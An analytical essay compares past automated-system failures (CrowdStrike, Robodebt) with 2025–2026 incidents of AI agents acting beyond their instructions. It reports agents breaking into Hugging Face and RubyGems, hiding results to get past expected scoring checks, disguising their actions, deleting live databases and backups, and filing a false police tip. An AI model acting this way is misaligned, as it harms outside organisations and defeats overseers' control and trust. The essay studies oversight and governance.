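The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack, and in 2024 customers had little control over when those files arrived. On July 19, one of the files crashed millions of Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2024).

The technical details come from CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CrowdStrike was investigating itself, so its findings deserve more caution than a regulator's, although it is frank about the errors.

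This type of file could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because every earlier file of this type had a wildcard in the 21st position, which matches any value, so Falcon never had to read the missing item. On July 19, one of the new entries required a specific value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st item, accessed memory it wasn't permitted to read, and crashed Windows.

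CrowdStrike had tested this type of file with 12 automated cases, all with the wildcard in the 21st position. A checking program also examined the new file, but it assumed that Falcon would supply 21 items. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's explanation that it released the file based on the earlier tests, its trust in the checking program, and the success of previous files, but none of these was evidence about the 21st item.

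CrowdStrike released files of this kind without staging them, and staging this one would probably have limited the damage. The next routine message from Windows was enough to trigger the fault, so the first computers to receive the file would have crashed almost at once, and CrowdStrike could have held it back from the rest. But staging the release of the underlying software in February, when the mismatch first appeared, would not have revealed the problem.

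Outside certification didn't catch the fault either. CrowdStrike puts each new version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification tests with the files current at the time, but files it sends out later can change what the certified program does.

Crashed computers can stay offline after the supplier has found the mistake. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online on July 29, ten days after the faulty update. The remaining 1% was within the normal weekly variation.

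### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt was slow by comparison. Australia's Department of Human Services designed it to recover welfare overpayments, and it relied on income averaging.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She then appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she reported nothing, so the system calculates a debt she doesn't owe.

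According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That averages about 250 people a day, compared with Knight's roughly 1,500 trades a second, so officials had plenty of time to stop.

They also had plenty of warning. In November 2014, eight months before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging did not accord with the legislation. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found no evidence that the department passed this advice on. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government continued it for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

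The earlier harm formula fits this case too, with a slow rate and a very long time to stop. Noticing wasn't the difficulty.

Some officials treated the calculation's output as proof of wrongdoing. Internal legal advice apparently relied on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income. The Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage reproduced by the lobby group Self-Employed Australia. According to Information Age, the Commission found that the consequences included emotional stress, financial hardship and deaths.

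### Comparing the four

| Case | Speed | Copies or people affected | Ability to stop it | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | About 4 million trades in 45 minutes | One faulty server, later all eight; 154 stocks | No automatic stop, and no rule for when staff should disconnect | Poor: Knight lost over $460 million |
| Flash Crash | A fall of more than 5% in under five minutes | Most of the US stock market; extreme prices in over 300 securities | An automatic five-second pause | Good: prices recovered within the hour, and exchanges cancelled the worst trades |
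| CrowdStrike | Crashes soon after the file arrived | Millions of computers | No staged release that would have halted the file early | Computers recovered within about ten days; lost working time did not |
| Robodebt | About 250 people a day for over four years | More than 400,000 people | Officials could have ended it at any time | Money can be repaid; distress and deaths cannot be undone |

Knight's loss was below the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. CrowdStrike's failure probably qualifies, since an average loss of $500 on each of two million computers would be enough, but this is a calculation, not a measured cost. Robodebt's unlawful debts came to more than US$1 billion at the exchange rates of the time, though a demand for money isn't the same as a loss, and some people will never have paid. Robodebt was the slowest of the four systems, yet it has one of the best claims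 to be called a catastrophe and did the clearest harm to people. The government had four years in which to intervene, but that time didn't help the victims.

The cases also make it harder to blame haste. Knight's faulty code dated from 2005, CrowdStrike's had been in use for five months, and Australian officials had outlined Robodebt a year before it started. Knight may have been in a hurry, because the SEC approved the exchange's new program only on July 3, less than a month before it opened. But the SEC didn't blame the deadline, and a second technician could have checked the eight servers without causing a delay. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to test the systems or plan how to stop them.

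### What changed afterwards

After the Flash Crash, regulators and exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped across all American markets for the next five. Market-wide circuit breakers already existed, but the fall on May 6 hadn't been large enough to trigger them. A common pause addresses the problem caused by firms pausing separately, because everyone stops and returns together.

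The best evidence that pauses work is the five-second halt during the crash, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more of them. But this is only one event, and prices might have recovered at that moment anyway, since low prices attract buyers. Circuit breakers also respond to price moves, so they are a poor defence against a failure like Knight's. A stock that drifted by 7% over 45 minutes would never have triggered one, however many of the trades were mistakes.

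In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, which requires brokers to have automatic pre-trade controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond the firm's financial limits. Brokers must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. The last parts of the rule took effect at the end of November 2011, eight months before Knight Capital's trading program failed.

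Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule after listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. They hadn't asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice that the rule required something different. Knight had also been warned in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally quoted prices based on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't look for the same weakness in others.

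The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule, less than 3% of what the failure had already cost the firm. The rule was meant to apply before harm occurred, but in Knight's case it worked only as a penalty afterwards, because nobody outside the firm had tested whether the controls existed. It is much harder to know how many other failures the rule has prevented, since blocked orders don't make the news.

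CrowdStrike's reforms raise the same difficulty. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes a new system that sends files to successive groups of computers before general release and lets customers control how they receive them. If this works, a bad file will crash only a few machines, and the public may never hear of it. But the files describe new attacks, so a customer who waits for one is unprotected against those attacks until it arrives.

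Australia has made the least progress. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question, which directly addresses what went wrong in 2014. It also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) says that neither the framework nor the monitoring body has appeared, and that under some newer programs a reviewer who disagrees with an automated decision can only order the system to make it again.

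Accountability has been slow too. In March 2026, more than six years after Robodebt ended, Australia's anti-corruption commission published its report on six people referred to it over the scheme (NACC, 2026). The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms better protect individuals' rights but do little about the structural reasons why governments build such systems.

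A few years without a failure after a reform are weak evidence that it worked, because rare failures are far apart even when nobody has changed anything.

### How far the lessons apply to AI agents

All four systems followed fixed rules, which greatly helped the investigators. CrowdStrike could trace its crash to one missing value, add a check, and say that the same scenario was now "incapable of recurring". A developer can't easily promise that about an AI agent, because the agent may respond differently to the same request and nobody wrote out its behaviour line by line. It is therefore harder to learn from an agent's failure and to know that a repair has worked.

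But fixed rules were a large part of what went wrong. SMARS made an average of nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order, which any clerk would have recognized as an error. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt's automation as having "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". An AI agent that could read the student's payslips might see that she had earned nothing while on benefits. We can reasonably expect agents to avoid some of the stupidest failures of older software.

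A hard limit on the size of its positions would have saved Knight, because Power Peg could do only one thing and the limit would have stopped it. The same limit is a weaker safeguard against a more flexible agent, which may try another route to its goal when it meets the limit. The people who set the limit therefore have to consider the other routes as well.

The lesson about speed applies only partly to agents. An agent that takes ten seconds per action could complete 270 actions in the 45 minutes that Knight's failure lasted, so a company would need around 15,000 copies to match Knight's 4 million trades. But agents' actions may be harder to reverse. The exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the Flash Crash because they had a record of every trade and authority over everyone who had made one. Nobody has that authority over an agent that has sent emails, moved money and changed files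 at a dozen companies.

The organisational failures apply most directly to AI agents, because they don't depend on the kind of software. A company can ignore its own warning emails, or fail to connect a limit to its controls, whether it runs a trading program or an AI agent. Staff with no instructions about when to disconnect an agent would be in much the same position as Knight's staff were.

All this evidence has a selection problem, because investigators study deployments that failed. Suppose a thousand companies install new software without a second check, and one of them has a disaster. Investigators will correctly report that the check was missing, but the other 999 companies also skipped it without harm. The four cases can show that such failures are possible and how they develop, but not how often fast deployment fails. They also can't prove that a missing check made the difference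 unless someone compares companies that had the check with companies that didn't.

A little of that comparison is possible within Knight, where other groups had written procedures for installing code and one trading group had programs that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit. The firm therefore knew about the missing safeguards and could afford them. The selection of cases also leaves out some failures that never become public. Knight's $7.5 million mistake with the test data was a serious warning, but it might have stayed inside the firm if a far larger loss hadn't brought in the SEC ten months later.

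## What have AI agents done outside their instructions since 2025?

Since the summer of 2025, AI agents have deleted companies' live databases, broken into outside computer systems and sent forms to government offices without anyone telling them to. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude. Their reports are often frank, but they cover only what the two companies looked for and chose to publish.

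### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, including an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sealed environment to keep them off the internet.

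METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened when some agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks. Two staff members at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and came across others doing the same. About 1,200 agents shared a message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in five days. One agent organised the others, sending them hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, some after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

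Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held the flags back because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents then broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the scoring. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to get around. It is hard to see how anyone would have put this on a list of risks beforehand.

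According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live system, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They altered one private repository, but the change never reached a product. They also used a user's account at a second company and a customer's application at a third.

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It didn't find evidence that the attackers were its own agents until July 20, nine days after the main intrusion began.

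OpenAI had been getting warnings for two months. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and the next day responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again by another route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

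The sequence resembles what happened at Knight Capital, but it is more worrying. Knight's staff never acted on the 97 emails, whereas OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts and fixed what they found, but still misjudged the problem. This was partly because the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand what the message board meant.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates METR investigated, which excluded the events in May, and could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Each was so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to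 OpenAI's models. It also admits worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three break-ins by Claude at real organisations, the earliest in April. Claude's instructions said the test machines had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other. Claude therefore hadn't escaped from the test environment.

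In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which gave the model a way into a security company. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

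In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. The case dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model gained administrator access to an outside system, changed account settings and read one person's private information, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four.

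Anthropic revised its explanation as well as its count. In July it called the events closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had kept stating that it was in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had edited the evidence Mythos 5 could see and restarted it from points partway through its attack. With clearer signs that the target was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model's restraint also became less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

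They also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these figures are weak evidence about behaviour on real systems. The revised explanation is the more important finding, because the company best placed to know had first given too reassuring an account, and correcting it took six weeks of experiments.

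Other developers have had similar incidents. A Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* lists Google among the companies that have disclosed such incidents. The Next Web blames the testing supply chain and not the models, but both contributed. All four of Anthropic's cases came from one partner's exercises and involved four different models, which suggests a problem with the exercises. However, a model that reliably stopped at the first sign of a real target would have made the misconfiguration nearly harmless.

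### Agents that had internet access on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in tests in July 2026. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm and published the results on August 4. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the agents were capable of, so the results don't show how often products on sale would take unauthorised actions.

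On October 9, Anthropic disclosed milder cases from its own tests, including 20 visa applications to the US State Department. A department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). All were incomplete, and the department processed none. Anthropic also described a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, couldn't use the copy, and submitted the real form instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats this as the visa case, though PJ Media notes that Anthropic didn't name the agency.

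During a test on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a Philadelphia police website that asks the public for tips and submitted a false one about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called that delay unacceptable in a statement quoted by Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The model had instructions not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but nothing explicitly barred it from submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example text. Instructions cannot list every action of this kind, which most people would know to avoid without a rule.

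Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, and the outcomes support that judgment. The White House nevertheless responded that day by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. Geo News also reports that OpenAI apologised in September after one of its agents hacked an Australian government portal for health data.

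### RubyGems and the problem of attribution

On May 11 and 12, 2026, someone uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software. Its maintainers responded by closing sign-ups for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to OpenAI's internal agents.

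The evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the RubyGems attack comes mainly from the packages themselves. Hundreds of them had "oai" in their names or author fields, which is suggestive but easy to fake. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds it more convincing that the packages fetched documents similar to those fetched by agents that had taken over disused wikis, and used similar methods. OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own.

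OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports. The remaining dispute is about what the agents were doing. The two descriptions can be reconciled, because the agents were doing a benign task, collecting documents that British councils publish for anyone to read, but did it by flooding a public service with malicious software. Kitts and colleagues also found that the agents had tried to steal users' access keys. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempt worked, but nobody can entirely rule it out.

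The researchers say OpenAI had never told RubyGems about the attack. Willison points out that either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face inquiry, or it found the attack and didn't disclose it. In August, OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without permission. If Kitts and colleagues are right, the RubyGems attack happened two months earlier.

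Other attributions are weaker. The research group Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website and presumes it was connected to OpenAI's agents, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. OpenAI has acknowledged unplanned activity on the websites of the SEC and the US Census Bureau.

### Deletions in ordinary use

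Released products have also done damage, though less dramatically. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database, the live one that a business runs on. The software vendor AgentVault (2026) retells the case in a blog post.

A similar but worse accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which provides software to rental businesses and was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor. The outage lasted 30 hours. Faster monitoring would not have helped, because no one can step in within nine seconds. Backups normally make a software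 accident reversible, but the agent was able to delete those too.

| Event | Date | Setting | Harm | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | July 2025 | Released product | Loss of a live database | The user |
| Visa applications | August 2025, May 2026 | Test | None known | Anthropic, up to 13 months later |
| Anthropic's four breaches | From January 2026 | Test | Theft of credentials and data, deleted records, malicious software on 15 systems | Anthropic, after as long as seven months |
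| PocketOS | April 2026 | Released product | 30-hour outage and lost data | Evident from the outage |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Internal agents | Sign-ups closed for four days | RubyGems by May 12; researchers identified the source in September |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Test | Theft of credentials, private code and some internal data | Hugging Face by July 16; OpenAI identified its agents on July 20 |
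| UK tests | July 2026 | Test | None found | The institute, by August 4 |
| Police tip | July 2026 | Test | None known | Anthropic, 72 days later |

### What kept the harm small

None of these accounts reports a death, an injury or a loss close to a billion dollars. In several cases, a person or system on the receiving end stopped the damage. A spam filter caught the police tip, PyPI's security system removed the malicious package, and a maintainer refused. The argument that fast deployment could lead to catastrophe depends on failures that the surrounding systems cannot absorb, which mostly did not happen here.

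Those systems already faced regular abuse, though. Police tip lines have spam filters because people have always sent them junk, and the people who run software libraries expect malicious uploads. The controls of a water plant may have no comparable defenses, because strangers can't usually send them instructions. The record therefore shows that agents do limited harm to systems that regularly face abuse, but it includes hardly any cases involving other systems.

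Time limits also helped. In most of the test cases, it took days or longer for anyone to notice the problem, but the harm stayed small because the runs ended by themselves. Each run in Anthropic's four cases lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped early on July 12, before OpenAI knew they were involved, and METR couldn't establish why they stopped. An agent that a company leaves running for months would have no such time limit.

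The test cases are weaker evidence of risk to customers, because the developers had removed safeguards that their products normally have. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three breaches it disclosed in July. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. But both companies were assessing their own safeguards against events they already knew about, which is easier than catching something new. Filters against hacking also wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because deleting files is part of a coding agent's normal work.

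The evidence is stronger on whether developers can contain their agents, and notice when they fail to, than on how likely agents are to do serious damage. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost track of agents they were testing, despite having money, skilled staff and every reason to avoid embarrassment. Victims could sometimes see an attack but not who was behind it. The developers weren't reading their own complete records, a failure that would matter a great deal if an agent were doing serious damage.

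### What incident databases can and cannot show

Taken together, these cases show that many of the agents went wrong when they couldn't do their task as set. Some ExploitGym tasks had no solution, Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its intended target, the early Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its target, and the practice government form didn't work. Anthropic has since added a test with no permitted solution. Hoefer expects that a larger body of reports would also show which safeguards catch which failures. But we can't work out from these cases how often an agent with an impossible task causes trouble, because they don't include the agents that simply gave up.

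Totals of AI agent incidents depend heavily on what the compiler includes. The Orca AI Incident Archive, a public database run by an AI company, had 354 records in September 2026, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). Of these, 85 were research and 70 were policy developments, while only 127 involved confirmed harm and only 25 were labelled as agents running out of control. The security company Manifold lists 59 incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

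Totals also depend on who reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 21 cases from Anthropic's documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that investigates and publishes more will look worse, so these counts don't show whose agents misbehave more often. METR warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. The older AI Incident Database, which isn't limited to agents, is biased toward incidents that happened after deployment. Only 2% of its cases happened before deployment, according to MIT, whereas most of the serious agent cases of 2026 happened in tests. Developers and researchers are also still looking into tens of thousands of episodes, some of them routine tests, according to an Axios report based on unnamed sources and relayed by Digital Trends.

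Delays in disclosure distort the most recent figures. In Manifold's list, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure is 70 days, so a count made in December 2026 will miss many events from October and November. A fall in the latest months could just mean that some events haven't been disclosed yet.

The most serious gap in the data is how much people use agents. Orca's records rose from about 10 a month in 2025 to about 26 a month in 2026, but this doesn't establish whether agents became more dangerous per use. They did if their use only doubled over that time, but they became safer if it quadrupled.

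Anthropic and the UK institute did publish denominators for their searches and tests, and the resulting rates show how much depends on the choice.

| What was counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute: runs with any unauthorised action | 122 runs with internet access | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic, July: runs that breached a real organisation | 141,006 runs that might have reached the internet | 1 in 23,500 |
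| Anthropic, September: the same, with the fourth case added | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |

The first rate is more than five million times the last, but they measure different things. The institute counted any unauthorised action by agents with internet access. For its last figure, Anthropic counted only serious breaches and included a huge number of transcripts in which Claude probably had no chance to commit one. None of the three rates measures how often agents act without authorisation in customers' everyday use.

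Even an excellent count of agent tasks would be little help in estimating the risk of catastrophe, because no catastrophes have occurred. Suppose that each of 481 million transcripts had been an independent trial with the same small chance p of a catastrophe. The chance of seeing none would be about e<sup>−481,000,000p</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 160 million. A clean record would therefore let us rule out, with 95% confidence, any risk higher than that. But if the world's agents carried out ten billion tasks a year, a risk of 1 in 160 million would still mean about 60 catastrophes a year. Nobody believes the true figure is close to that, but a clean record in tests, even one this long, can't rule it out.

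A useful denominator would also need a sensible unit. Road safety researchers divide crashes by miles driven, which works because a mile is roughly as dangerous for one car as for another. But an agent's run may last ten seconds or 34 hours, and may involve sorting photographs or changing a live database. It would be better to count hard-to-reverse actions than runs, and only the companies that operate the agents could count them.

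## Should AI be governed like any other powerful technology?

Governments can't work out from the incidents of 2026 how likely a catastrophe is, so they have to write rules without knowing. They could treat AI as they eventually treated electricity, cars and aircraft, by regulating the uses that can hurt people. The best-known argument for this approach is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

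In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy as deeply as electricity did, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it with methods engineers already understand. In their view, both the benefits and the dangers come from use, so the pace of research matters much less than the pace of adoption. They describe what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, so a reader can accept their forecast and still worry about the worst 1% of outcomes.

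### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor are calm mainly because organisations are slow to trust new software with important decisions. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or fare, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test. For example, Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, where one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but it missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

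Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access to AI from use of it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day.

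The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to transform the world much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer, replies that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend months approving a tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot today, and he cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a medical association's survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably measured different things, and neither shows how often doctors followed bad advice.

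Alexander has the better argument when the worry is a single large accident. Suppose a country has 1,000 water companies, and 990 of them wait ten years before letting an AI agent control their chlorine. Adoption is slow, but customers of the other ten companies face the danger from the first day, and those companies are unlikely to be the most careful. Slow adoption still helps in one way, because a fault shared by every copy of the agent can poison only ten towns' water instead of a thousand.

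Figures from 2026 support both sides. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. That is fast for large companies, though the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that AI use among American firms in general, as measured by a Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The wider economy also looks normal so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) points to average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising pay for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

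None of these figures distinguishes an agent that drafts memos from one that can shut down a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a system will have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. The PocketOS accident is a counterexample, because an agent with a routine task could also delete the company's live database. A company can therefore give an agent a consequential job without deciding to.

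Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. Programming may now be an exception. According to the essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), programmers at some companies now write very little code by hand. Much of the code AI writes will do no harm if it fails, but CrowdStrike's faulty file shows how much damage one mistake in widely used software can do.

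A commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says Narayanan told an interviewer that he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This account is second-hand, and people could disagree about what counts as "fairly general-purpose."

### Who pays for accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can make companies careless, as it did in American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation. In each industry, companies could save money on safety because workers, passengers or customers bore the consequences. Regulation stopped this by making companies bear the cost of poor safety themselves, through inspections, liability or labelling. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same remedy to work for AI, one sector at a time. They also think market forces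 will prevent much of this carelessness, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company that counts only its own profits has little reason to slow down when other people would suffer the harm. But historically, the rules often came late. Thompson describes an early period of "safety chaos" as a normal stage for a new technology. In 1911, 146 people died in the Triangle Shirtwaist garment factory fire in New York. A normal technology can still cause a catastrophe, so calling AI normal doesn't settle whether to act early.

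Narayanan and Kapoor discuss two cases that fit their argument badly. One is a company so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation for the harm it caused, such as one whose agent controlled almost every consumer device and wiped people's data. The other is social media, where regulators have been slow and researchers still dispute which harms the companies caused. When a car crashes, by contrast, everyone can see whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. AI agents on the open internet look closer to social media, because outside researchers needed four months to link the RubyGems attack to OpenAI.

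### Four driverless-car companies

To show that safety can pay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of driverless cars, as they stood in April 2025.

| Company | Safety practice, by their account | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment and voluntary openness | Best safety results, and ahead of Cruise |
| Cruise | More aggressive deployment, with worse safety results | Had lost its licence and was about to shut down |
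| Uber | A notoriously lax safety culture | Had sold its driverless-car unit |
| Tesla | Aggressive deployment, with frequent accusations that it used customers as testers | Facing lawsuits and regulators, with the outcome still open |

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause success here. That is plausible, but four companies is a very small sample. If success had nothing to do with safety, the safest of the four would still be the most successful one time in four by chance. Tesla's case was unresolved, which leaves only three companies to compare.

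There are other possible explanations. Waymo may have been patient because its parent company, Alphabet, which also owns Google, has plenty of money. A company that is behind or short of money may take risks because it is already losing, in which case its failure would have led to the carelessness. Hindsight may also have shaped the descriptions of each company's culture, since people look for bad habits after a crash. A better test would be to rate many companies' safety practices before anyone knew which would succeed, and then compare companies with similar funding.

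The evidence is strongest for Cruise, where Narayanan and Kapoor can explain how poor safety hurt the company. Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. This supports a narrower claim, that poor safety can ruin a company when a regulator can see the crashes and revoke its licence. Companies usually need no licence to deploy an AI agent, so regulators have nothing similar to revoke.

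Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments have no obvious reason to race each other to allow unsafe AI into hospitals, because each would mostly harm its own patients. They compare this with nuclear power, where there was no race like the one for nuclear weapons. The comparison works for hospitals, but agents on the internet can easily do harm abroad. OpenAI has already apologised for an agent that hacked an Australian government portal.

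They leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs deeper study. That's a reasonable limit for one essay, but it excludes the danger that two navies' automatic defences will fire on each other, which good domestic regulation would do least to prevent.

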